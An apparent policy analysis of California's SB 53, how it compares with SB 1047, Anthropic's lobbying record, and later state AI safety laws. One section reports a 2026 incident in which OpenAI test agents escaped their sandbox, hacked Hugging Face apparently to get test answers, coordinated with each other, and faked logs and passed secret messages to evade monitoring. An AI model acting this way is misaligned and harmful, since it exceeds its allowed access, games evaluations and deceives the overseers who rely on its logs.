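Some late changes made the bill stricter. The July version had defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final version lowered the number to 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 came from. The July committee version had also exempted companies with low revenue from the transparency rules altogether, but the September text gave them some duties.

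### The Public Press account

Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, wrote the fullest outside account of these weeks. He focused on SB 53's weaker incident reporting, its lower fines, and the right it gave developers to redact trade secrets without showing the state the redacted text. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told him that the theft of a model matters even before anyone is hurt, because a thief with full control of the model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any theft that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

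SB 53's $1 million fine is for breaking the disclosure rules or the developer's own framework, not for causing deaths, so the article is wrong to divide it by 50 victims and arrive at $20,000 per life. A company could cause a catastrophe and owe no fine, or owe one when nobody had been hurt. The article also misdates the loss of liability in California. It lists liability among the things that sponsors lost to late amendments there and in New York, but in California it was gone by July, before the September bargaining.

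SB 53 protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which exists before any harm occurs. A December follow-up by the San Francisco Public Press reported that the law does not protect whistleblowers until after harm occurs. The article is right that the law covers far fewer people than SB 1047 would have. Existing California law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law.

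Winshell also tried to find out who had asked for what. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and when the newspaper asked his staff for names, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and groups had sent to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener's office. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, said the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics had taken part in the discussions, that Wiener had talked with TechNet, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic had also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates.

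"Technical assistance" could mean anything from correcting a definition to drafting a clause. Anthropic was also not the only company involved. KQED's story on the endorsement linked to a Politico report whose web address describes the September changes as made "with apparent input from OpenAI, others". That fits Amodei's later claim that the bill's authors made concessions so that at least one other large company would become neutral. OpenAI also told Newsom that companies complying with federal or international rules should count as complying with California's. The signed law allows this to a small extent, because the state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

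Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another co-sponsor, gave the most direct account of any request. He said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about employees who might reveal trade secrets or cause bad publicity, and that Encode took the concern seriously. He did not name any company. In a letter a year earlier, Anthropic had asked for contractors to lose protection under SB 1047, so it may have wanted the same in SB 53, but the letter does not show that it asked again.

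### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the largest cuts. It would have preferred a federal law but argued that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said that SB 53 put the working group's advice into practice through disclosure and spared smaller companies unnecessary burdens. It also argued that developers may be tempted to cut back their safety work and say less about it as models become more powerful, and that a legal duty to disclose stops rivals from gaining an advantage that way.

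In its endorsement, Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That fairly describes what Anthropic disliked in the July 2024 text of SB 1047, but it is less fair to the version Newsom vetoed. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill required "flexible policies" whose details were up to each company. That version kept some mandates, including the shutdown rule and the audits, and Amodei had worried about the audits. Still, Anthropic described the bill as more rigid after the veto than it had while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it.

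Anthropic named three ways to improve SB 53 later. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards and regulators to be able to update the rules. The September amendments had just removed some of the required detail, along with the Attorney General's power to update the law's coverage. Asking Wiener for those two cuts and then publicly asking for the opposite would be odd, so Anthropic's list is modest evidence that the requests came from others.

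The list in Anthropic's public announcement does not mention outside audits, the cut that departed furthest from the working group's advice. Anthropic's letter to the legislature, as the committee printed it, has no list. In it, Anthropic wrote only that no major bill is perfect and urged legislators to pass this one. Demanding amendments four days before the deadline might have endangered the bill. But the public announcement was about future laws, and Anthropic could have added audits to it at little risk.

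### The missing liability rule

In July 2024 Anthropic called shared liability after a catastrophe "the core of the proposal". The company also cited this liability in answer to the objection that developers could write themselves an undemanding plan.

SB 53 contains versions of the proposal's other two main rules, which require companies to publish a framework and be honest about it, but not the liability rule. It also matches several of Anthropic's smaller requests from 2024, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports, the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules, and an exemption for lawful activity by the federal government. If legislators used the letter as a template, they adopted the parts that burdened companies least.

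| Anthropic's proposal of July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework whose content the company chooses | Yes, on a list of topics the law sets |
| State may act if a company has no framework, ignores it or lies about it | Yes, with fines up to $1 million |
| State may act against an imminent catastrophic risk | No; the developer must report an incident that poses an imminent danger |
| Shared liability if a poor framework contributes to a catastrophe | No |
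| Framework's quality helps a court judge reasonable care | No such clause |
| No public report for each model | Public report for each model |
| No reports on internal use | Confidential summaries to the state |

SB 53 therefore gives the public and the state more information than Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have, but exposes developers to lighter legal consequences. Whether that makes it weaker overall depends on how much weight disclosure deserves. By Anthropic's own ranking, it is weaker. In August 2024 the company told Newsom that any law on frontier AI must provide transparency, create incentives to make safety plans effective, and minimize collateral damage. SB 53 does well on transparency and collateral damage, but its only incentive for effective plans is a fine for developers that ignore their plans, which does not help if the plan itself is poor.

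SB 53's lack of a liability rule leaves a smaller gap than it might seem to, because Anthropic had described its own proposed rule as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law", and that law still applies. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 does not limit any rights or remedies that people already have, and one of its findings states that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". A victim's lawyer could quote that finding and use the developer's published framework as evidence. But the finding creates no duty, and a court would have to decide without help from the legislature whether a developer shares responsibility when a criminal misuses its model. Under Anthropic's rule, the developer would have shared responsibility if its framework had fallen short and contributed to the disaster.

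Neither Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 nor its letter to the legislature mentions the missing liability rule. In the weeks when the bill was being finalized, the company publicly asked for other things. Amodei told KQED that SB 53 could go further, and he later said that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, so the company may have asked for liability in private.

Anthropic may have said nothing about the missing liability rule because it had concluded that the idea had no chance. Wiener had ruled liability out in July, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that it had been one of the opponents' loudest complaints about SB 1047. Some had claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail for what others did with their products. After liability was ruled out, the industry complained instead about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting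 state laws, mostly in Wiener's office. A less flattering explanation is that the rule would have exposed Anthropic to large claims, and the company was content to see it dropped. Anthropic's silence is consistent with either explanation. But in 2024 the company had proposed liability as the replacement for most penalties before harm, and a year later it endorsed a law that lacked it without publicly saying that anything was missing.

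This weakens the claim that SB 53 is simply Anthropic's law, since Anthropic had asked for a stronger one. But defenders who cite the 2024 proposal as proof of the company's commitment to tough rules also have to explain why Anthropic stopped mentioning the toughest rule in it.

### What the sequence can and cannot show

SB 1047 and SB 53 make a good comparison because Wiener wrote both, the same legislature passed them a year apart, and Newsom decided on both. He vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which fits Amodei's view of what could become law.

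But several things besides the difference in strictness could have made Newsom readier to sign SB 53 than SB 1047. The working group wrote in its final report that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal budget bill, which Wiener took as encouragement. As Transformer reported, most frontier developers had also signed a European code that obliged them to write safety frameworks, so a California law requiring the same would add less work. Anthropic also supported SB 53 without conditions, after a much more hesitant letter about SB 1047.

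The opposition also shrank. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations against SB 1047, while the committee's September analysis lists nine that opposed SB 53 outright or unless amended. The counts are not strictly comparable, because a chamber of commerce represents thousands of members, but the difference is large. The drop could mean that weakening the bill had reduced opposition, or that opponents expected to gain less from fighting it once the governor had promised to regulate.

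The votes changed less than the opposition did. SB 53 passed the Assembly 57 to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047, but its final Senate vote of 29 to 8 was almost the same as SB 1047's 30 to 9. The privacy committee had approved the stricter July version of SB 53 by 10 to 0. Legislators do not seem to have needed the September cuts to pass the bill, so if the cuts were necessary, it was probably to satisfy Newsom or the companies he listened to.

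The July version of SB 53 would have been the better test. It included audits, fines of up to $10 million and wider whistleblower protection, but no liability rule or duty of reasonable care. If Newsom had signed it, the September concessions would look needless, and if he had vetoed it, Amodei's case would be much stronger. He never had to choose, because his office took part in the talks that produced the weaker text. Neither Newsom nor Wiener has said what the office asked for, which would settle more than any comparison of the two bills.

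## What SB 53 has done since it took effect

The argument that a modest law is better than a vetoed one depends on the modest law having some effect. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and that summer California had an accident of roughly the kind Wiener had warned about.

SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework, but the developer decides most of what it commits to in that framework. The developer only has to explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it.

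Nobody routinely checks that companies keep these promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### Promises a company can rewrite

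A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time but must publish each material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A federal draft closely follows these rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to do two weeks of outside testing before every release, and a rival is about to launch first. The developer would violate SB 53 if it skipped the testing, but not if it first shortened the promised testing to two days and explained why. Customers and journalists could object to the change, but Amodei told Newsom in 2024 that public disapproval was only a "very soft incentive".

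Companies can also revise a framework to make it stricter. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after its models escaped from a test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic, which revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, is equally free to revise its framework. SB 53 requires a developer to explain changes to the framework the law mandates, but it doesn't require the developer to replace what those changes remove.

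The first public dispute over whether a company had broken its own framework came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

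OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it had explained this in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project objected that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

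OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by writing its interpretation into the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. Vague wording also makes a violation harder to prove, which gives cautious company lawyers a reason to promise little and to word it loosely.

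Before 2026 OpenAI would have risked only its reputation, but under the law it faced a possible fine and felt the need to say that it was "confident in our compliance". The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no known public ruling has settled which reading was right.

### Reports the public cannot read

Developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The California Legislature exempted both, along with whistleblower reports, from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports, if any, the office has received. Starting in 2027, the office must publish yearly summaries that do not identify the companies.

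Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a report may describe an unfixed security hole. But it leaves even legislators uncertain about compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had examined the bill, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the law is serving its purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. It defends this approach but says that California still has to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Cuéllar, a co-author, has since joined Anthropic.

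There is little evidence that SB 53 changed how companies work, partly because the largest developers already had frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model to improve security. A framework is supposed to have this effect, but OpenAI paused the work shortly after a very public failure, so it might have done the same without the law.

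### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to KQED, "an even more capable pre-release model". The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

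About 1,200 agents found a message board used for coordination by the agents, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

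On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law has four categories of reportable incident.

| Reportable incident under SB 53 | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury | No; no reported injuries |
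| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No; far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last category is harder to dismiss than Snow's answer suggests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception to evade monitoring. It happened during a test of hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception may not apply. OpenAI could still have argued that the behaviour did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

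METR published its findings about two weeks after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the logs. But in September his office still defended its position, telling Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether the state laws required a report.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because it covered incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody was injured. Examples included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. The attack fits both descriptions. OpenAI's best defence would have been that an attack to get test answers did not raise the risk of a $500 million disaster. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though he was defending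 his own bill while running for Congress.

The state would have learned little from a report on the July attack beyond what OpenAI soon made public. An earlier report could have been more useful, because OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. That month, its agents also hijacked a German website. The hijacking became public only when Reuters reported it in September. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

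SB 1047's yearly audits, due to begin in 2026, might have mattered more. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could investigate the attack only because OpenAI gave them access, and it limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded to the problem. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to check compliance with the whole bill, so OpenAI could not have excluded its safeguards from the audit.

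Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have helped prevent such incidents, but some of its rules would have been less useful here than they sound. The duty to assess a model and apply safeguards before using it did not cover training and evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. The legislature had clarified this exclusion at Anthropic's request. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

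The limit on fines that Anthropic won in 2024 would probably not have protected OpenAI. The amended bill allowed a fine when a violation caused theft or property damage, and these agents had broken into another company's systems and reached its customers' data. The state would still have had to prove that OpenAI had violated one of the bill's rules.

### Who can safely warn the state

Without compulsory audits, California depends heavily on insiders to report problems like the one in May. The San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, leaving out most other staff as well as freelancers, temporary workers and board members. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

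The newspaper compared this with federal laws for aviation, car and railway workers, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. California's health care law even protects patients. Newsom's working group had recommended protecting AI contractors too.

SB 53 would not protect a contractor who warned the state about strange network traffic during an AI test, thinking it dangerous but not knowing of any broken law. It would protect an employee who gave the same warning, if that employee was responsible for such risks and had reason to believe the problem posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It might not protect a colleague on the product team who saw the same traffic.

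The protection also has a financial gap, because SB 53 protects pay and benefits but does not mention clawbacks of equity. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the law a partial success, because employees can now report that a developer has hidden a critical incident, ignored its framework or made false statements about it. Tech Policy Press welcomed the secure channel for raising concerns but warned that the law's narrow coverage might discourage other employees from speaking up. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press in November 2025 that he had no plans to change the law.

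### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

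The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its precautions. SB 53 addresses much the same conduct, but the complaint's title page instead cites older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law also bans unlawful business practices in general, so the Attorney General could use it to argue that OpenAI violated SB 53. No one is known to have been fined under SB 53 itself.

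The older laws may be easier to use than SB 53. Under them, Bonta does not have to connect OpenAI's conduct to a disaster with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and he can ask a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits. SB 53 does not expressly give him either power, whereas SB 1047 would have let him seek a court order for any breach. The basic penalty under the unfair competition law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the orders probably matter more than the fines.

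The investigation also produced information that had not become public under SB 53. OpenAI admitted to the state that agents had slipped out of its control in tests on more than 80 occasions, according to the complaint, but it had made only 27 of these public. Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

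California was able to act without a stricter AI law, as a defender of SB 53 could point out, but it acted after the attack and used powers it had before SB 53.

Newsom's office says SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. The request somewhat supports the idea that a modest law can become stricter over time, although it came after a public hack that, according to the state, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

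## Whether later state bills were held down to SB 53's level

Critics of Anthropic also worry about SB 53's effect outside California. If it became a ceiling, later bills would have lost any duties beyond SB 53's during negotiation. Amodei thinks it became a floor, in which case later laws would have included its duties plus others that survived negotiation. Much of the argument over whether a weak law was worth accepting depends on which view is right.

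Bills can also be weakened for reasons unrelated to SB 53. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several state bills had moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Newsom did not sign SB 53 until that September, so it can hardly have set the limit for those bills. The veto of SB 1047 or Anthropic's 2024 letter could have caused the shift. Changes to bills after SB 53 was signed are a better test of its effect.

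### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when SB 53 was still a narrow bill about whistleblowers and public computing. The New York bill was closer to SB 1047. It banned a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

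Early that September, either state could still have been the first to enact such a law, according to Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Newsom signed first, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. The New York legislature then amended it. New York governors often sign a bill after legislators agree to amend it later, which gives them more influence over the wording than a California governor has once a bill reaches his desk.

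| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
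| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |

The maximum penalty for a first violation fell by 90 percent, to SB 53's level. The ban on releasing dangerous models was dropped, as was coverage of companies that spend heavily on training but have little revenue. These changes are the best evidence that SB 53 limited how strict later state bills could be.

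The amended New York law remained stricter than SB 53 in some ways, however. It kept the shorter reporting deadline and a higher fine for repeat violations. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that the law lets New York write rules under it and requires large developers to file current information about their ownership and business with the state. SB 53 has neither provision. But the New York law is weaker than California's in one respect, because it has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to CSIS.

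Sources differ on when New York dropped its audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state "initially passed" one, then quietly dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. CSIS says only that the requirement appeared in the bill's initial version, met fierce opposition and was missing from the signed text. If legislators had already removed it by June 2025, SB 53 cannot have been the reason.

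Neither account says that Anthropic asked for the final changes. Hochul had the power to insist on them, and much of the industry wanted them. She may also have stayed close to California's law for protection. In the month she signed, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a state with unusual rules would have been an easier target.

### Clark's objection to the bill

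Anthropic publicly criticised the RAISE Act before Hochul signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the bill seemed to allow multi-million-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations", and called this "a real risk to smaller companies".

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, called this misleading. He said the bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing, and that courts normally reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He also said an "army of lobbyists" was already portraying the bill as a burden on startups, and that Clark's language helped them. He defended the 72-hour deadline, saying that financial companies in New York already report cyber incidents that quickly and that the first report could be short.

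Samin accuses Clark of lying, arguing that he must have known about the $100 million threshold. Clark's claim was wrong about startups in the usual sense of the word. It could be true of a heavily funded company that had spent $100 million on training but was still much smaller than Google. The bill set only maximum fines, so a large fine for a small error was legally possible, and Clark may have meant no more than that. But he was warning the public about a bill that would have regulated his own company, and he didn't mention the threshold, the fact that most weakened his warning. It is fair to criticize him for that omission even if he didn't intend to deceive anyone.

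The final law addressed both of Clark's complaints by lowering the fines and excluding smaller companies through a revenue threshold. Many other opponents had made the same complaints, so this is weak evidence that he caused the changes.

His criticism fit Anthropic's public position at the time. In a June 2025 op-ed against a proposed ban on state AI laws, Amodei argued that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency" and not too prescriptive or burdensome. In 2023 he had told the Senate that the law should require testing and auditing at regular points during training. So while California and New York were deciding whether to require audits, Anthropic was publicly asking for less than it had two years before. WIRED later counted Anthropic as a supporter of both states' new transparency rules, though by then New York's were much lighter than the bill Clark had attacked.

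### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California had removed the same requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier.

Most of the Illinois law resembles California's and New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if somebody is in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).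 Fines are the same as New York's, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Illinois also added duties on how companies handle internal whistleblower reports. It reserved AI regulation to the state, so Chicago cannot pass stricter rules. That provision is a legal ceiling, but only for cities and counties.

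Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The auditor checks only whether the developer has followed its own published framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework can pass. Vague promises are also hard to audit. NYU Stern quotes one developer's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", which the developer can satisfy without consulting any outside experts.

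SB 1047's auditors would also have checked for reasonable care, and its audits would have started two years before those in Illinois. But the Illinois audits start two years earlier than the ones Wiener gave up in SB 53 would have.

Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that the audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern replies that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop these, and that checking a company against its own framework does not require agreement on how safe a model should be. Anthropic had also complained about immature standards in 2024, but it did not join the trade groups this time.

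Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois SB 315 before it passed, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). The House approved it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (Airia, *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework*, 2026).

### How Illinois legislators chose the bill

*Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) gives the most useful account of how Illinois settled on this text. Legislators held two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills and negotiated privately with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital.

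State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, had previously sponsored the Senate version of a stricter bill, Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705. She moved to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the negotiations. Moore does not say who drew the red lines, but they probably weren't Anthropic's, since Anthropic had supported HB 4705.

The compromise gave up more of the rules on children than of the rules on catastrophes. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* had proposed both outside audits of large frontier developers and plans to protect children from chatbots. SB 315 kept the audits.

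People in the Illinois statehouse also told Moore that the industry would rather have states adopt matching rules than different ones. Ann O'Leary, a vice president at OpenAI, welcomed SB 315 because it joined the California and New York laws in "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". A company that wants uniform rules has a reason to resist the first state to add a duty, which creates pressure for a ceiling. But it has much less reason to resist later states that add the same duty, because it already complies. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If so, a company that has to pay for an audit in Illinois loses little when California requires one too, and the industry's preference for uniform rules starts to raise the common standard.

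### The liability shield

Another Illinois bill would have put the law below SB 53's level. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability when their models caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This included attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer would lose the protection only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. The developer also had to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no provision for enforcing this requirement.

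SB 53 left existing liability law alone, but SB 3444 would have overridden much of it for the largest disasters. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low" because this kind of fault is hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped legislators in New York and Rhode Island write bills that increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

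OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill in April 2026, which Munis credits WIRED with reporting first. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Anthropic would have benefited from the shield as much as its rivals, so its opposition is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that it always lobbies for whatever burdens it least. This evidence is limited because the experts Munis interviewed expected SB 3444 to fail anyway, and opposing it brought Anthropic good publicity and made a competitor look bad. By May, OpenAI was supporting SB 315.

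The episode also partly shows where Anthropic stood on liability after SB 53, when it stopped talking about the liability it had proposed in 2024. It still wanted companies to face the liability that existing law imposes for catastrophic harm, but it did not revive its own stronger proposal. SB 3261, the alternative it supported in Illinois, added liability only for harm to children. For catastrophes, the bill required a published plan and incident reports.

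### Massachusetts, California and other states

The most demanding of the 2026 proposals came from the Massachusetts Senate. It would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. By contrast, an Illinois auditor could approve a model that had passed the developer's own tests, even if those tests were inadequate. CSIS found that another Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, only required developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, as SB 53 does.

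Anthropic and the other two companies took opposite sides on the evaluations, with Anthropic almost certainly in favour. Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems and that the company wanted states to pass tougher laws. He called the 2025 laws an important start that policy now had to move beyond.

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September. One of them, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and undergo independent child safety audits. These audits concern child safety rather than catastrophic risk, so they do not fill the gap in SB 53, which reached Newsom a year earlier without an audit requirement. But SB 1119 does show that he was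 willing to sign a compulsory AI audit into law.

Other attempts to go beyond SB 53 made less progress. Michigan's HB 4668 would require outside audits, but it was not close to passing when CSIS reviewed it in mid-2026. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licensing system for independent verifiers. The enacted law only requires a legislative commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

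The table leaves out duties that merely repeat SB 53.

| Bill | What it would add to SB 53 | Outcome | Anthropic's documented position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk; 72-hour reports; fines up to $30 million | Legislature amended it after Hochul signed | Clark criticised it |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 72-hour reports; ownership filings; state rulemaking; repeat fines up to $3 million | Law | Supported, according to WIRED |
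| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028; 72-hour reports; ownership filings; repeat fines up to $3 million | Law | Supported |
| Illinois HB 4705 | Outside audits; child protection plans and reports | Sponsor of the Senate version moved to SB 315 | Supported |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nothing; would shield developers from liability | Experts expected it to fail | Opposed |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Independent risk evaluations every four months | Proposed | Split from Google and OpenAI, apparently in favour |
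| California SB 1119 | Child safety audits for companion chatbots | Law | Unclear |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Outside audits | Not close to passing in mid-2026 | Unclear |
| Virginia SB 384 | Licensed verifiers in early versions | Law, but only a study | Unclear |
| Bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana | Stronger duties, according to Amodei | No frontier safety law by October 2026 | Amodei says the company advanced them |

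Two later laws exceed SB 53, so it was not strictly a ceiling. But none of the laws requires reasonable care, bans the release of a dangerous model or creates liability for a catastrophe. For those who thought the duty of care was the important part of SB 1047, SB 53 has therefore remained a ceiling. Legislators have added ways to check what developers report and raised the penalties for breaking the rules, but developers still decide how safe their models must be. The Massachusetts proposal comes closest to changing that.

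### Amodei's account of the state work

In his December 2026 post, Amodei says Anthropic advanced bills stronger than SB 53 in several states, including Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, and was instrumental in passing the Illinois law.

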